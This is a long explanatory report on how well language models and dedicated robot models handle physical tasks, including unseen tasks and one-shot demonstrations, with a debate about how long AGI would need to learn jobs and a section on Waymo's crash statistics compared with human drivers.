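Robocurve tests other companies' models on real robots. Its founders told their investor, in Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, that Claude Fable 5 sometimes beat MolmoAct2, a newer version of MolmoAct, at simple tasks. In Robocurve's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra chose where the gripper should go, and standard software worked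 out the joint angles. Blanco's *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (2026) puts the cost per run at $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1, which also failed at fine work.

Other trials soon followed. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had Astra control a two-armed robot from camera images and pick out particular objects. On the harder of two tests, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, against 30% for conventional robot software. 虎嗅网 also reports that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, showed Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra then did the task with a robot arm on the first attempt. This is an example of a robot using a video that records neither forces nor robot commands, though one success doesn't establish a success rate.

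*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that several groups have given Astra recorded demonstrations as part of its input. These demonstrations are still task-specific data, but showing a model one demonstration takes minutes, far less time than recording enough to fine-tune a VLA.

The newest models have improved quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests them on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Earlier systems had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

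Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one index, and general language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 25% of the tasks in August and on 43% in November.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote, and then ten test episodes in new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. This needn't conflict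 with the failure to stand the G1 up in July, since steering a robot that can already walk is much easier than getting one off the floor.

Language models do worse on longer jobs. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, has ten scenes from real workplaces, with jobs such as making milk tea and coffee and working as a cashier. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored zero for manipulation. Much of this may be because a long job requires many steps to succeed in a row. A system that manages 41% of short tasks would get through five in a row only about 1% of the time, if its failures were independent and it couldn't recover from them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) lists long tasks and recovery from failure among the main problems left, now that Astra comes close to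 solving many separate benchmarks.

Training on robot recordings or simulations may have contributed to all of Astra's results. Outsiders can't rule this out, because OpenAI employs roboticists and doesn't publish its training data. At Anthropic, by contrast, Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's progress in Project Fetch didn't come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics.

### Speed, perception or knowledge?

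Critics have offered three explanations for the failures: the models respond too slowly, they misjudge where things are, or they lack knowledge of how objects behave. Each has different consequences for training. Faster computers would make the models respond faster, and better vision would help with every task at once. Models that lack knowledge of forces might need practice, possibly with each new kind of contact.

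Slow output prevents a language model from balancing a robot in real time. 虎嗅网 reports that when Astra took over a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds. But slowness can't explain why no model stood the humanoid up in July, because the simulator paused until each model responded. It is also a poor explanation for Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece, which doesn't move while the model generates its output.

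Slowness makes these systems expensive. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra used about 22.6 million tokens (the pieces of text and images that a model processes) per task when it controlled a robot directly, and 12.5 million when it shared the work with a VLA. A faster policy can therefore take over part of the work, even if it wasn't trained on the task, as MolmoAct did when Mythos Preview used it to succeed on the three new tasks.

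The evidence for poor spatial perception is stronger, at least for the models of mid-2026. Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the image from the gripper's camera and ask what object was under it and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts). Nothing else about the model or the arm changed, so the model must already have been able to do much of the rest of the job. Depth maps, which show the distance to everything in view, didn't help, apparently because the models had trouble picking out the one distance they needed.

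A compass reading helped the models in the same way when they steered the Go2. On the real robot, Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin, misjudged it as out of the way to the left and steered straight into it. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards a table that it had seen reflected in a glass door. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 controlled a drone. It matched or beat a system that people had built with the help of AI coding agents on four of five parts of a task, including finding and following a person, but couldn't build an accurate 3D model of the office. In the real office it made a similar mistake to the other models and flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

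Perception has since improved. In the RoboColiseum tests, which 华尔街见闻 covered in October, the leading language models beat specialised robot policies at spatial understanding and following instructions, although image noise and a partly blocked lens still lowered all their scores. The language models remained behind the best specialised policy at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, so better spatial understanding was not enough for those tasks.

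Language models sometimes seem to lack knowledge that they have but don't use. In one RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. A language model can surely explain what pot handles are for, so the hint seems to have led it to use knowledge it already had, much as hints helped models choose the right calculation in DominoBench. A householder could give such a hint in a few words. Models also fumbled when the testers withheld a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact. A manufacturer could write that description once for each robot.

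Tasks with complicated contact provide the best evidence that something more is missing. The Galbot Team found that Astra struggled to coordinate several fingers to move an object within the hand. The failure to stand up the humanoid is further evidence, since it happened with the clock stopped and didn't depend much on vision. Standing up requires pushing against the floor with the right forces in the right order, and a description of how to get up leaves out nearly all of that.

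The failure with the puzzle piece is harder to interpret. A model could miss the slot because it misjudged the position by a few millimetres, or because it didn't recognise that the piece had caught on the edge and needed a nudge. If a model given the exact coordinates still failed, perception could not be the explanation.

A little practice is enough for some tasks but not for others. After its five practice episodes, GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a cart on a conveyor. In the dishwasher task, the models that Artificial Analysis tested put a total of five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine.

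## Robot models tested on tasks absent from their training

Language models have a lot of general knowledge but little experience of moving anything, while dedicated robot models learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of recorded movement. Testing robot models can therefore show whether practice at some physical tasks prepares a system for others. Researchers have used "unseen" to describe tests ranging from familiar chores in a new kitchen to untying shoelaces.

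### How a robot model turns an instruction into a motion

A VLA begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from still pictures and text. Developers then add a second network that produces motions. In Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.7, the language model has four billion parameters (roughly, weights) and the network for motions has 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Many recent VLAs produce a motion in three steps:

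1. The vision-language model converts the latest camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers, which represent what is in view and what the user wants.
2. The second network starts with random numbers and uses those lists to refine them, over several passes, into a short sequence of joint movements.
3. The robot makes the movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

Knowledge from the web mainly helps a robot model recognize what an instruction refers to. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, give the example of a vision-language-action model (VLA) that can "move coke can to Taylor Swift". It learned what the singer looks like from web pictures and how to move a can from robot recordings. But the same kind of model fails to untie a shoelace if the recordings don't include that skill, because still pictures don't show how a lace moves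 when someone pulls it.

Ye and colleagues, a team at Nvidia, built a world action model called DreamZero, which they released in February 2026. It begins as a video generator that has learned from huge numbers of web videos. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the recent camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, showing the robot doing the job, together with the joint commands that would produce that video.
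3. The robot carries out the commands while the model works on the next stretch.
4. The system replaces the generated pictures with what the cameras actually recorded, so that mistakes in the video don't build up.

A single network does all this, but the probability it learns splits into two parts:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

Here "past" means the camera images so far and the current joint positions, and "video" means the next stretch of video. The first part describes what should happen next. The second describes which commands would make it happen, and it doesn't include the instruction. A robot that has learned which commands move its gripper along a given path can therefore use that knowledge for any job. For a new job, such as untying shoes, it mainly needs a good video of the job, and the web has many videos of people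 doing that.

The results partly support this explanation. Most of DreamZero's failures came from mistakes in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out accurately. Making the video generator larger raised progress on simple pick-and-place tasks from 21% to 50%. Varied recordings also worked better than the same number of hours of repetitive ones (50% against 33%), as we'd expect if the robot mainly had to learn how its commands change what the camera sees. VLAs trained on the same varied recordings scored 0% on these simple tasks at both sizes, so the comparison doesn't show how much video prediction would add to a VLA that works.

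V-JEPA 2, Meta's world model, searches through possible actions for one that leads to the goal. DreamZero generates actions directly, without that search. But DreamZero needs two of Nvidia's most powerful chips to produce seven sets of commands a second, while some vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce more than 20 on an ordinary graphics card.

### New objects, places and combinations

Many robot models have trouble even with the easier grades of novelty. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 120 simulated tasks that all involved picking things up and putting them somewhere. The policies had learned from recordings of real robots, so the scenes were new but the motions were mostly familiar. The best policy, Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5, succeeded 28.0% of the time, and its success rate fell to 15.3% when the instructions were vaguer.

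Changes in appearance mattered much less. On two simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under every change of lighting. Its success rate fell to 60% when the testers moved the camera on the robot's wrist. These results are simulated, but four of the policies ranked in the same order in RoboLab as in a test on real robots, which would happen by chance only one time in 24.

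*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve VLAs on new examples of familiar kinds of task and on tasks outside the training data. The models averaged 32.9% on the familiar kinds and 7.2% on the unseen tasks. On unseen tasks that required combining several skills, they averaged 2.8%, and nine of the twelve never succeeded.

Scores varied widely between models. On tasks outside the training data, π0.5 scored 45.5%, while the other eleven models averaged 3.7%. π0.5 scored 22.0% on the new combinations. All twelve had trained on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks with only 67 objects. One of them, SimpleVLA-RL, succeeds 99.1% of the time on LIBERO but scored 8.0% on VLA-GAUGE. The benchmark therefore mostly shows that models trained on a narrow range of tasks do poorly outside that range, and π0.5 probably did better because it had first learned from more varied recordings.

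Xiao and colleagues then took 27 scenes in which every model had failed. They recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 21 scenes, added variations, fine-tuned π0.5 on this data and tested it on the other six scenes, which shared no task with the 21. Its score rose by 72.4 percentage points. Six scenes are too few for a precise estimate, but a gain that large is good evidence that practice on related tasks can replace practice on the task itself, as Baxter's mathematics predicts.

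Other systems have done better with new places and combinations. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 planned simple movements in unfamiliar laboratories without training on the task or a reward for succeeding. This is mostly evidence about new objects and places.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs of compositional generalization". The model recombined skills from different tasks to use kitchen appliances that were new to it. RoboLab and VLA-GAUGE tested only the company's older models, so those models' low scores don't contradict this result. But the company chose the appliances and ran the trials itself, so a shared benchmark would make the improvement easier to judge.

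### New goals and new motions

DreamZero's main test included much harder kinds of novelty. Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a mobile two-armed robot, in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and offices. They then chose ten tasks absent from the recordings, including ironing, painting with a brush and pulling a cart. The robot attempted each task eight times, in new places with new objects.

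A second test used a single robot arm, the Franka, and a public collection of recordings called DROID. It included 20 tasks whose verbs don't appear in DROID, with two attempts at each. Most scores include credit for completing part of a task.

| Model | AgiBot, familiar tasks: progress | AgiBot, new tasks: progress | Franka, new tasks: progress | Franka, new tasks: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
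| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% | 49% | 22.5% |
| Best pretrained VLA in each test | 27.4% | 16.3% | 33% | 12.5% |
| VLA without earlier robot training | Near 0% | Under 1% | – | – |

The familiar tasks also took place in new surroundings, so the difference between 62.2% and 39.5% roughly measures how much difficulty a new task added beyond that of a new place. The pretrained VLAs had trained on thousands of extra hours of recordings from other robots, which may have included some of the ten tasks, yet DreamZero made more than twice as much progress.

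The ten tasks vary in how new they are. Taking a hat off a mannequin, where DreamZero scored 85.7%, is a new goal, but the robot can reach it by grasping and lifting, which it had practised many times. Untying a shoelace or ironing requires new motions and new kinds of contact. If the hat task and a few similar ones raised the ten-task average of 39.5%, that figure overstates how well DreamZero handles new motions.

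The full-success scores come from very few attempts. DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts with the Franka arm, while the best VLA completed 5 and another completed 3. The difference between 9 and 5 could easily be chance. The evidence for better transfer therefore comes mainly from the progress scores, which are consistent across both robots.

AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark, separates degrees of task novelty more clearly. Zhou, Ye and colleagues trained models on 18 tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and tested them on 23 others (*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*). Thirteen of the new tasks share some objects or motions with the training tasks, and ten share neither. The best existing vision-language-action model, π0, succeeded 21.7% of the time on the thirteen and 12.0% on the ten.

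Most of that 12.0% comes from taking a USB stick out of a computer, which π0 managed 97.3% of the time. A robot can do this by gripping the obvious object and pulling. On the other nine tasks, which include scooping and putting a rope in place, π0 averaged about 2.5%. Transfer to really new motions was close to zero for models of that generation.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5. They gave it 18 related demonstrations as text, listing the coordinates of the objects and the main gripper positions, and had it write gripper positions for the new task. It succeeded 30.1% of the time overall and about 11.6% on those nine hardest tasks. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so the test avoided the perception problems that language models have on real robots. Even so, the result suggests that a general model can extract more from demonstrations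 of other tasks than a VLA trained directly on them.

### New bodies and tools

After training DreamZero on the AgiBot, Ye and colleagues adapted it to another two-armed robot, the YAM, with only 30 minutes of recordings. It could then follow instructions involving objects missing from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The two robots have similar grippers, and the tests were all versions of picking and placing, so the change of robot was fairly small. The researchers expect robots with more joints to need more data.

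π0.7 made a different kind of move. Physical Intelligence reports that it enabled a new robot to fold laundry although the company had no recordings of that robot doing so. The job was familiar from other robots and only the body was new, which is useful to a company that sells software for many robots but doesn't show that the model could have worked out folding for itself.

The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, but that robots using it are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) tested a version that runs on the robot itself and reports substantial overall improvements over an earlier model on tasks outside the training data. A householder can't tell from this how often the robot will succeed.

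*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robotics company Generalist's August 2026 announcement of its model, describes a robot using tools that were not in its fine-tuning demonstrations. Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot found a banana in place of the brush, it swept with the banana. When it found a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl, without any instruction to do that.

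The tool and the contact were both new, though the model had just practised getting this block into this bowl, so it only had to work out how to do it another way. A person would need this kind of behaviour to fix a door with whatever is in the drawer. But Generalist presents it through example videos and gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the robot succeeds.

### Learning from one demonstration

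GEN-1.5 can also learn from a demonstration without any change to its weights. A person usually records the demonstration with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recording contains sensor readings and gripper movements. The user puts this 3- to 12-second recording into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then tries the task immediately.

Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zip and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of demonstrations per task (about 50 minutes in all) and ten updates to the weights, it succeeded 83% of the time. The updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

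The user can also put two demonstrations in the memory at once. When one showed unzipping a pouch and the other showed taking money from it, the robot did both in a row, adding movements between them that neither demonstration contained. This was a new combination of known steps, although the robot had received the demonstrations only seconds earlier.

A ten-second recording is still task-specific data, but needing one hardly counts against a system. A householder could record the demonstration while the robot waits, and a person learning the same task would often ask to see it done. The 59% success rate is a more serious limitation, since few people would let a robot work on their pipes if it failed four times in ten.

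Recording a video of a person is even cheaper because it requires no special grippers. In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a world action model these videos instead of written instructions. They trained it on 43 simulated tasks and tested it on seven others, including opening a microwave and stacking three blocks. It succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the best rival, which had only written instructions. Its success rate ranged from 84.9% for placing an empty cup to 9.0% for stacking the blocks.

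Much of the gain came from the videos. A version that used them without large-scale robot pretraining succeeded 36.4% of the time, while a similar model given written instructions succeeded 11.0% of the time. However, an AI system had generated these videos of people from recordings of a robot doing the same tasks. Zero-WAM never trained on the recordings of the seven test tasks, but the experiment relied on them to produce the videos, so it doesn't show that the whole procedure works without robot demonstrations.

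The tasks on a real robot were less novel, mostly involving new objects and new combinations of familiar steps. Zero-WAM put an object in a container in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 43.3% for the rival model. It moved three objects in a given order in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 10.0%, and inserted two legs into a tabletop in 16.7%, compared with 0%. Each model made 30 attempts at each task, so the first difference is only three attempts, but the second is seven.

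*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) describes a robot system that still needs data for each task but aims to minimize the effort of collecting it. Researchers gave a robot one demonstration of each of 1,000 everyday tasks, involving more than 400 objects, in less than 24 hours. For each task, the system retrieves a suitable demonstration and uses it first to align the gripper with the object, then to guide the movement. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* notes that this was done on a real robot arm.

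The demonstrations averaged under 90 seconds each. At that rate, recording one demonstration of each of the 312,500 useful five-step jobs imagined earlier would take about ten months of continuous work. Real five-step jobs would take longer to demonstrate, and one demonstration may not prepare a robot for every kitchen. But the number of tasks is a weaker argument against recording them all if each needs one demonstration instead of hundreds. Someone would still have to think of every job beforehand, which a general system would make unnecessary.

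### Does the robot follow the instruction?

A robot can pass some of these tests without using its instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language-action model (VLA) in the usual way and a second version that received camera images but no instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, the normal version succeeded 47.8% of the time and the version without instructions 44.6%.

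The second version could do this because each scene in the training data almost always went with the same task. If every recording that shows a closed cabinet is a recording of someone opening it, a policy can learn to open cabinets whenever it sees one. In symbols, with *v* for the images, *l* for the instruction and *a* for the action,

π(a | v, l) = p(a | v) · p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)

The last fraction measures how much better the action explains the instruction than the images alone do. When the images already reveal the instruction, the fraction is close to 1, and the policy reduces to p(a | v), which doesn't depend on the instruction.

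Lian and colleagues confirmed this with tasks in which the same scene allows several jobs, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The version without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time on these tasks, compared with 97.4% for the normal version. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the version without instructions hardly ever succeeded.

A policy's score on familiar tasks may be weak evidence that it can follow instructions for new ones. A robot that has seen bathroom taps only in recordings of people turning them on may respond to "take the handle off" by turning on the tap. Ye and colleagues saw similar behavior in their pretrained VLAs, which often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was. A robot that does this can earn partial credit on an unseen task without following the instruction, so some of the VLAs' 16.3%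 progress probably reflects habit.

A good test of unseen tasks should therefore offer several possible jobs in each scene and compare the robot's results with those of a version that gets no instruction. This would cost little, because it needs no new objects or robots. Training also seems able to fix part of the problem. Lian and colleagues rewarded their model for actions that reveal which instruction it received, and its success rate in the different-looking scenes rose from 55.2% to 66.5% without any new data.

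### How anyone can know that a task was unseen

Researchers can say confidently that a task was absent from a model's training only when they control the training data. In AGNOSTOS, the lists of training and test tasks are public, but several of the models had also learned from other robot recordings, and no one has compared every recording with every test task. The most trustworthy tests tend to use models trained from scratch on a small, known dataset, which are also the models least likely to generalise.

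Ye and colleagues collected their 500 hours of recordings for this purpose, so they know what the recordings contain. They define a task as a motion together with a type of object. Folding a black shirt after practising on a red one is a familiar task, but folding socks is a new one. Socks would count as unseen even for a robot that had folded shirts, shorts and towels, though most people would call that a new object rather than a new task. The robot had never practised untying shoes or ironing clothes, but DreamZero's video generator was probably trained on videos of people doing both, much as a child sees others do a task before trying it.

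To check its dustpan example, Generalist searched descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes from the training data and found nothing closely similar. But the search compared only written descriptions, so it could have missed someone lifting crumbs in a dustpan and tipping them out if the scene was described as "cleaning the kitchen floor". Generalist says only that the behaviour is absent to the best of its knowledge.

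The claim that the ten one-demonstration tasks were absent from training is weaker. Generalist says that it didn't deliberately include these tasks in the training data and that it chose them without regard to what the data contain. The recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open jars and zips. Some of the ten tasks may therefore be familiar, and the company compares a single demonstration to reminding the model of "something it nearly knows". The 59% result shows that the model can quickly work out which task someone wants, but it doesn't show that similar tasks were absent from its training.

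Removing every jar from the data and training the model again would answer the question for jars, but GEN-1.5 had been in training for more than eight months. A quicker test would use an object that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as a newly designed latch that opens with an unusual twist and pull. TwinFlipper, the flipper game, applied the same idea to language models. If a robot model could open the latch after one demonstration, or with only a written explanation, earlier practice with that latch could not explain its success.

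### Partial progress and short tasks

Progress scores can make a robot seem more useful than it is. On RoboLab's most complex tasks, π0.5 earned an average score of 0.44 out of 1 but finished the task only 13.5% of the time. The score is useful to researchers because it shows that the robot can often do part of a task. But in a home, an unfinished job, such as a tap taken apart and not put back together, can be worse than no attempt at all.

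Short tasks also make a model look more capable than it is. In one real-robot experiment, the language-model method from AGNOSTOS had to stack some cups, put them on a plate and place a mango on top. It stacked the cups 40% of the time, got them onto the plate 25% of the time and finished the whole job 5% of the time. If a job required five tasks like those in GEN-1.5's test, with a 59% chance of success at each and no second attempts, a robot would finish it about 7% of the time. At 83% per task, it would finish about 39% of the time.

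Longer jobs therefore depend on noticing mistakes and trying again. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's claim that its system can handle chores with hundreds of steps. If it can, it must be correcting itself often. In this system, one model plans and checks while a VLA produces the movements, which resembles the pairing of language models with VLAs in Anthropic's experiments.

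DreamZero is of little use for plumbing repairs yet, because it keeps only about six seconds of video in memory. A robot running it could lose the record of which valve it had just closed. DreamZero also struggles with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key in a lock, and fitting a tap washer takes at least as much precision.

### How much experience came before the one demonstration

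When Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, the model's training data totaled more than half a million hours of people doing physical work while wearing recording devices. A person awake for 16 hours a day would need about 86 years to get that much experience, nearly five times the age of an 18-year-old. GEN-1.5 was trained for months longer and probably learned from more data. If we count all of that training, its ability to learn from one demonstration doesn't make it as efficient a learner as a person.

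None of the pretraining data for Generalist's GEN-1 model came from robots. For each new task, the company trained it on about an hour of robot recordings, from which it had to learn both the task and how to use the robot's body. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time. The company's earlier model, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a version of GEN-0 with no pretraining averaged 19%.

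The comparison between the two versions of GEN-0 is more informative, because GEN-1 also used better training methods. It suggests that general experience of handling objects, gained with human hands, more than tripled what a robot could learn from data for a particular job. The benefit varied a lot between jobs. Results rose from 2% to 50% for the vacuum cleaners and from 42% to 62% for the phones.

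Every copy of a model can share this experience, so a household robot could still learn a new chore in ten seconds in somebody's kitchen. ARC Prize starts counting when a system is first given the task, so its method would exclude the half a million hours of earlier experience. Those hours would matter to someone who thinks an intelligent machine should need only as much data as a person gets in childhood.

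The companies' own products suggest that task-specific data remains useful. Since 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside developers use its latest models, and it invites them to upload their own recordings and fine-tune the models for their robots. Fine-tuning makes sense even if a model can manage many new tasks unaided, because a business usually wants a robot that succeeds nearly every time. GEN-1 reached 99% success only with an hour of practice at each job.

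Generalist says that as pretraining went on, the number of training steps GEN-1.5 needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and eventually to one. It has also shown that the model's errors in predicting movements were still falling after eight months. Neither trend shows how much each extra hour of varied experience improves success after one demonstration or none. Developers could measure this by saving copies of a model at different stages of training and testing them all on the same newly invented objects.

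## Deployed robots and driverless cars, and the dispute over learning time

A robot can't practise a physical job faster than the world responds. A soufflé takes as long to rise for a robot as for a person, so the robot must wait for one to bake before it can use what it learned to make the next. If most jobs work this way, an AGI might need years of practice for each, however much it learned from every attempt. In 2023 two forecasters and one of their critics argued about how long this delay would be. Driverless cars, one of their main examples, have since carried millions of passengers and now have a public record.

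### Can practice be hurried?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten steps they thought were necessary for AGI to do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043. They gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. They estimated a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms for AGI and, if so, a 40% chance that someone would find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people.

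Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost every important skill by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A child who grew up strapped to a chair watching films, they say, couldn't then get up and go to college. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn quickly, playing 44 million games in nine hours, because a computer can simulate a board and work out who won with very little computation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had to get its feedback from real streets and had been working for 14 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that people take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, so an AGI invented in 2043 that learned in the same way would not be a working chemist or lawyer until about 2073.

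They suggest that developers could get round the problem by simulating the jobs, recording people at work with cameras and body sensors, or having many robots practise at once and pool what they learn. But one of these methods would have to work extremely well across the whole economy, which they think is less likely than not.

Their own soufflé example suggests a shorter delay. If each soufflé takes 45 minutes, a hundred in a row take 75 hours, or just over three days, and every copy of the machine then has the skill. A robot that needed all 8,576 hours of an electrician's apprenticeship could finish in a year by training around the clock. Learning would take decades only if it required a very long chain of lessons, each dependent on the one before, or if the results arrived very slowly.

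Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the 40% in an online reply. He pointed out that people learn to operate unfamiliar machinery within tens of hours, and that they draw on experience as remote as walking when they learn to drive. An AI system could draw on more closely related experience, such as predicting how physical surroundings behave, predicting what experts do and practising in simulation. Copies could also practise in parallel, and he thought 10,000 of them would cut the time needed at least tenfold.

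Some waiting remains, because each round of practice has to build on the last. Judging from existing methods of reinforcement learning, Christiano estimated that a system might need about 10,000 rounds in sequence. If each round takes an hour, that comes to nearly 14 months without a break. The total depends heavily on the length of a round:

| Length of one round | 10,000 rounds in a row |
|---|---|
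| 1 minute | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 27 years |
| 1 month | 830 years |

Christiano says it is hard to think of a physical task that gives no useful feedback within an hour. That seems right for most repairs, since a bad pipe joint usually drips soon after someone turns the water back on. But a gardener may wait months to find out whether a hedge survived pruning.

Practising in parallel takes less time but doesn't lower the total cost. If 10,000 robots each practise for 10,000 one-hour rounds, they use 100 million robot-hours, which would cost $500 million at the same $5 per robot-hour. A company might pay that to automate cleaning, but not to automate tuning church organs. Simulated practice would cost far less for jobs that developers can simulate well.

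Sanders answered with three examples. Driverless cars were learning more slowly than teenagers, he said, because simulations of traffic are imperfect and because test drivers and labellers have to judge whether a car drove well. He struggled to imagine thousands of copies of a program learning to teach swimming by practising on children, though he allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination. His third example was that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever and well read, because the job depends on relationships with customers, suppliers and staff. An AGI would have to simulate those people, or work as a manager in a thousand companies at once and combine the lessons.

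The swimming example is mostly about safety, since even a fast learner can't be allowed to let children drown while it experiments. The chief executive is the better example of slow feedback, because it may take a year to find out whether a decision was right, far longer than anything in Christiano's estimate.

Sanders also conceded that learning time would be no obstacle if AGI already existed, and that it would become one only if AGI arrived shortly before 2043. He was open to a figure above 40%. Christiano didn't accept that driving was a case of slow feedback. He thought driverless cars had taken so long because nobody had algorithms that learn as people do.

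Neither side tested its main premise. Christiano extrapolated his 10,000 rounds from the learning programs of the time and guessed the tenfold saving. He also assumed that experience of related tasks would carry over, which is much of what is in dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't measure how many jobs require long chains of lessons, and according to official records, about a third of US workers hold jobs that people can learn within a month. Their 20 to 30 years also include a childhood that a machine would need to go through only once.

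The answer has little effect on the forecast. Raising the 40% to 100% would lift the overall figure from 0.4% to 1%, with the other nine steps unchanged.

### Driverless cars since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that Waymo had not reached human-level performance, but added that commercial success within the decade wouldn't surprise them. By May 2026 Waymo had given 20 million driverless rides, half of them in the previous seven months, according to *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), from the podcast Training Data. The service reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

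The most careful comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Driverless-car companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules, so for *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

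TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, which the institute attributed to the small number of miles, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). The study covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo kept off freeways. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with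 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups may have been doing somewhat different kinds of driving.

Figures Waymo must file with California's transport regulator are fairly consistent with the study. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, including even the slightest contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that 22% of driverless-car crashes were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. Applying that percentage to the California rate gives about 1.3 per million miles, close to the rate for the earlier years.

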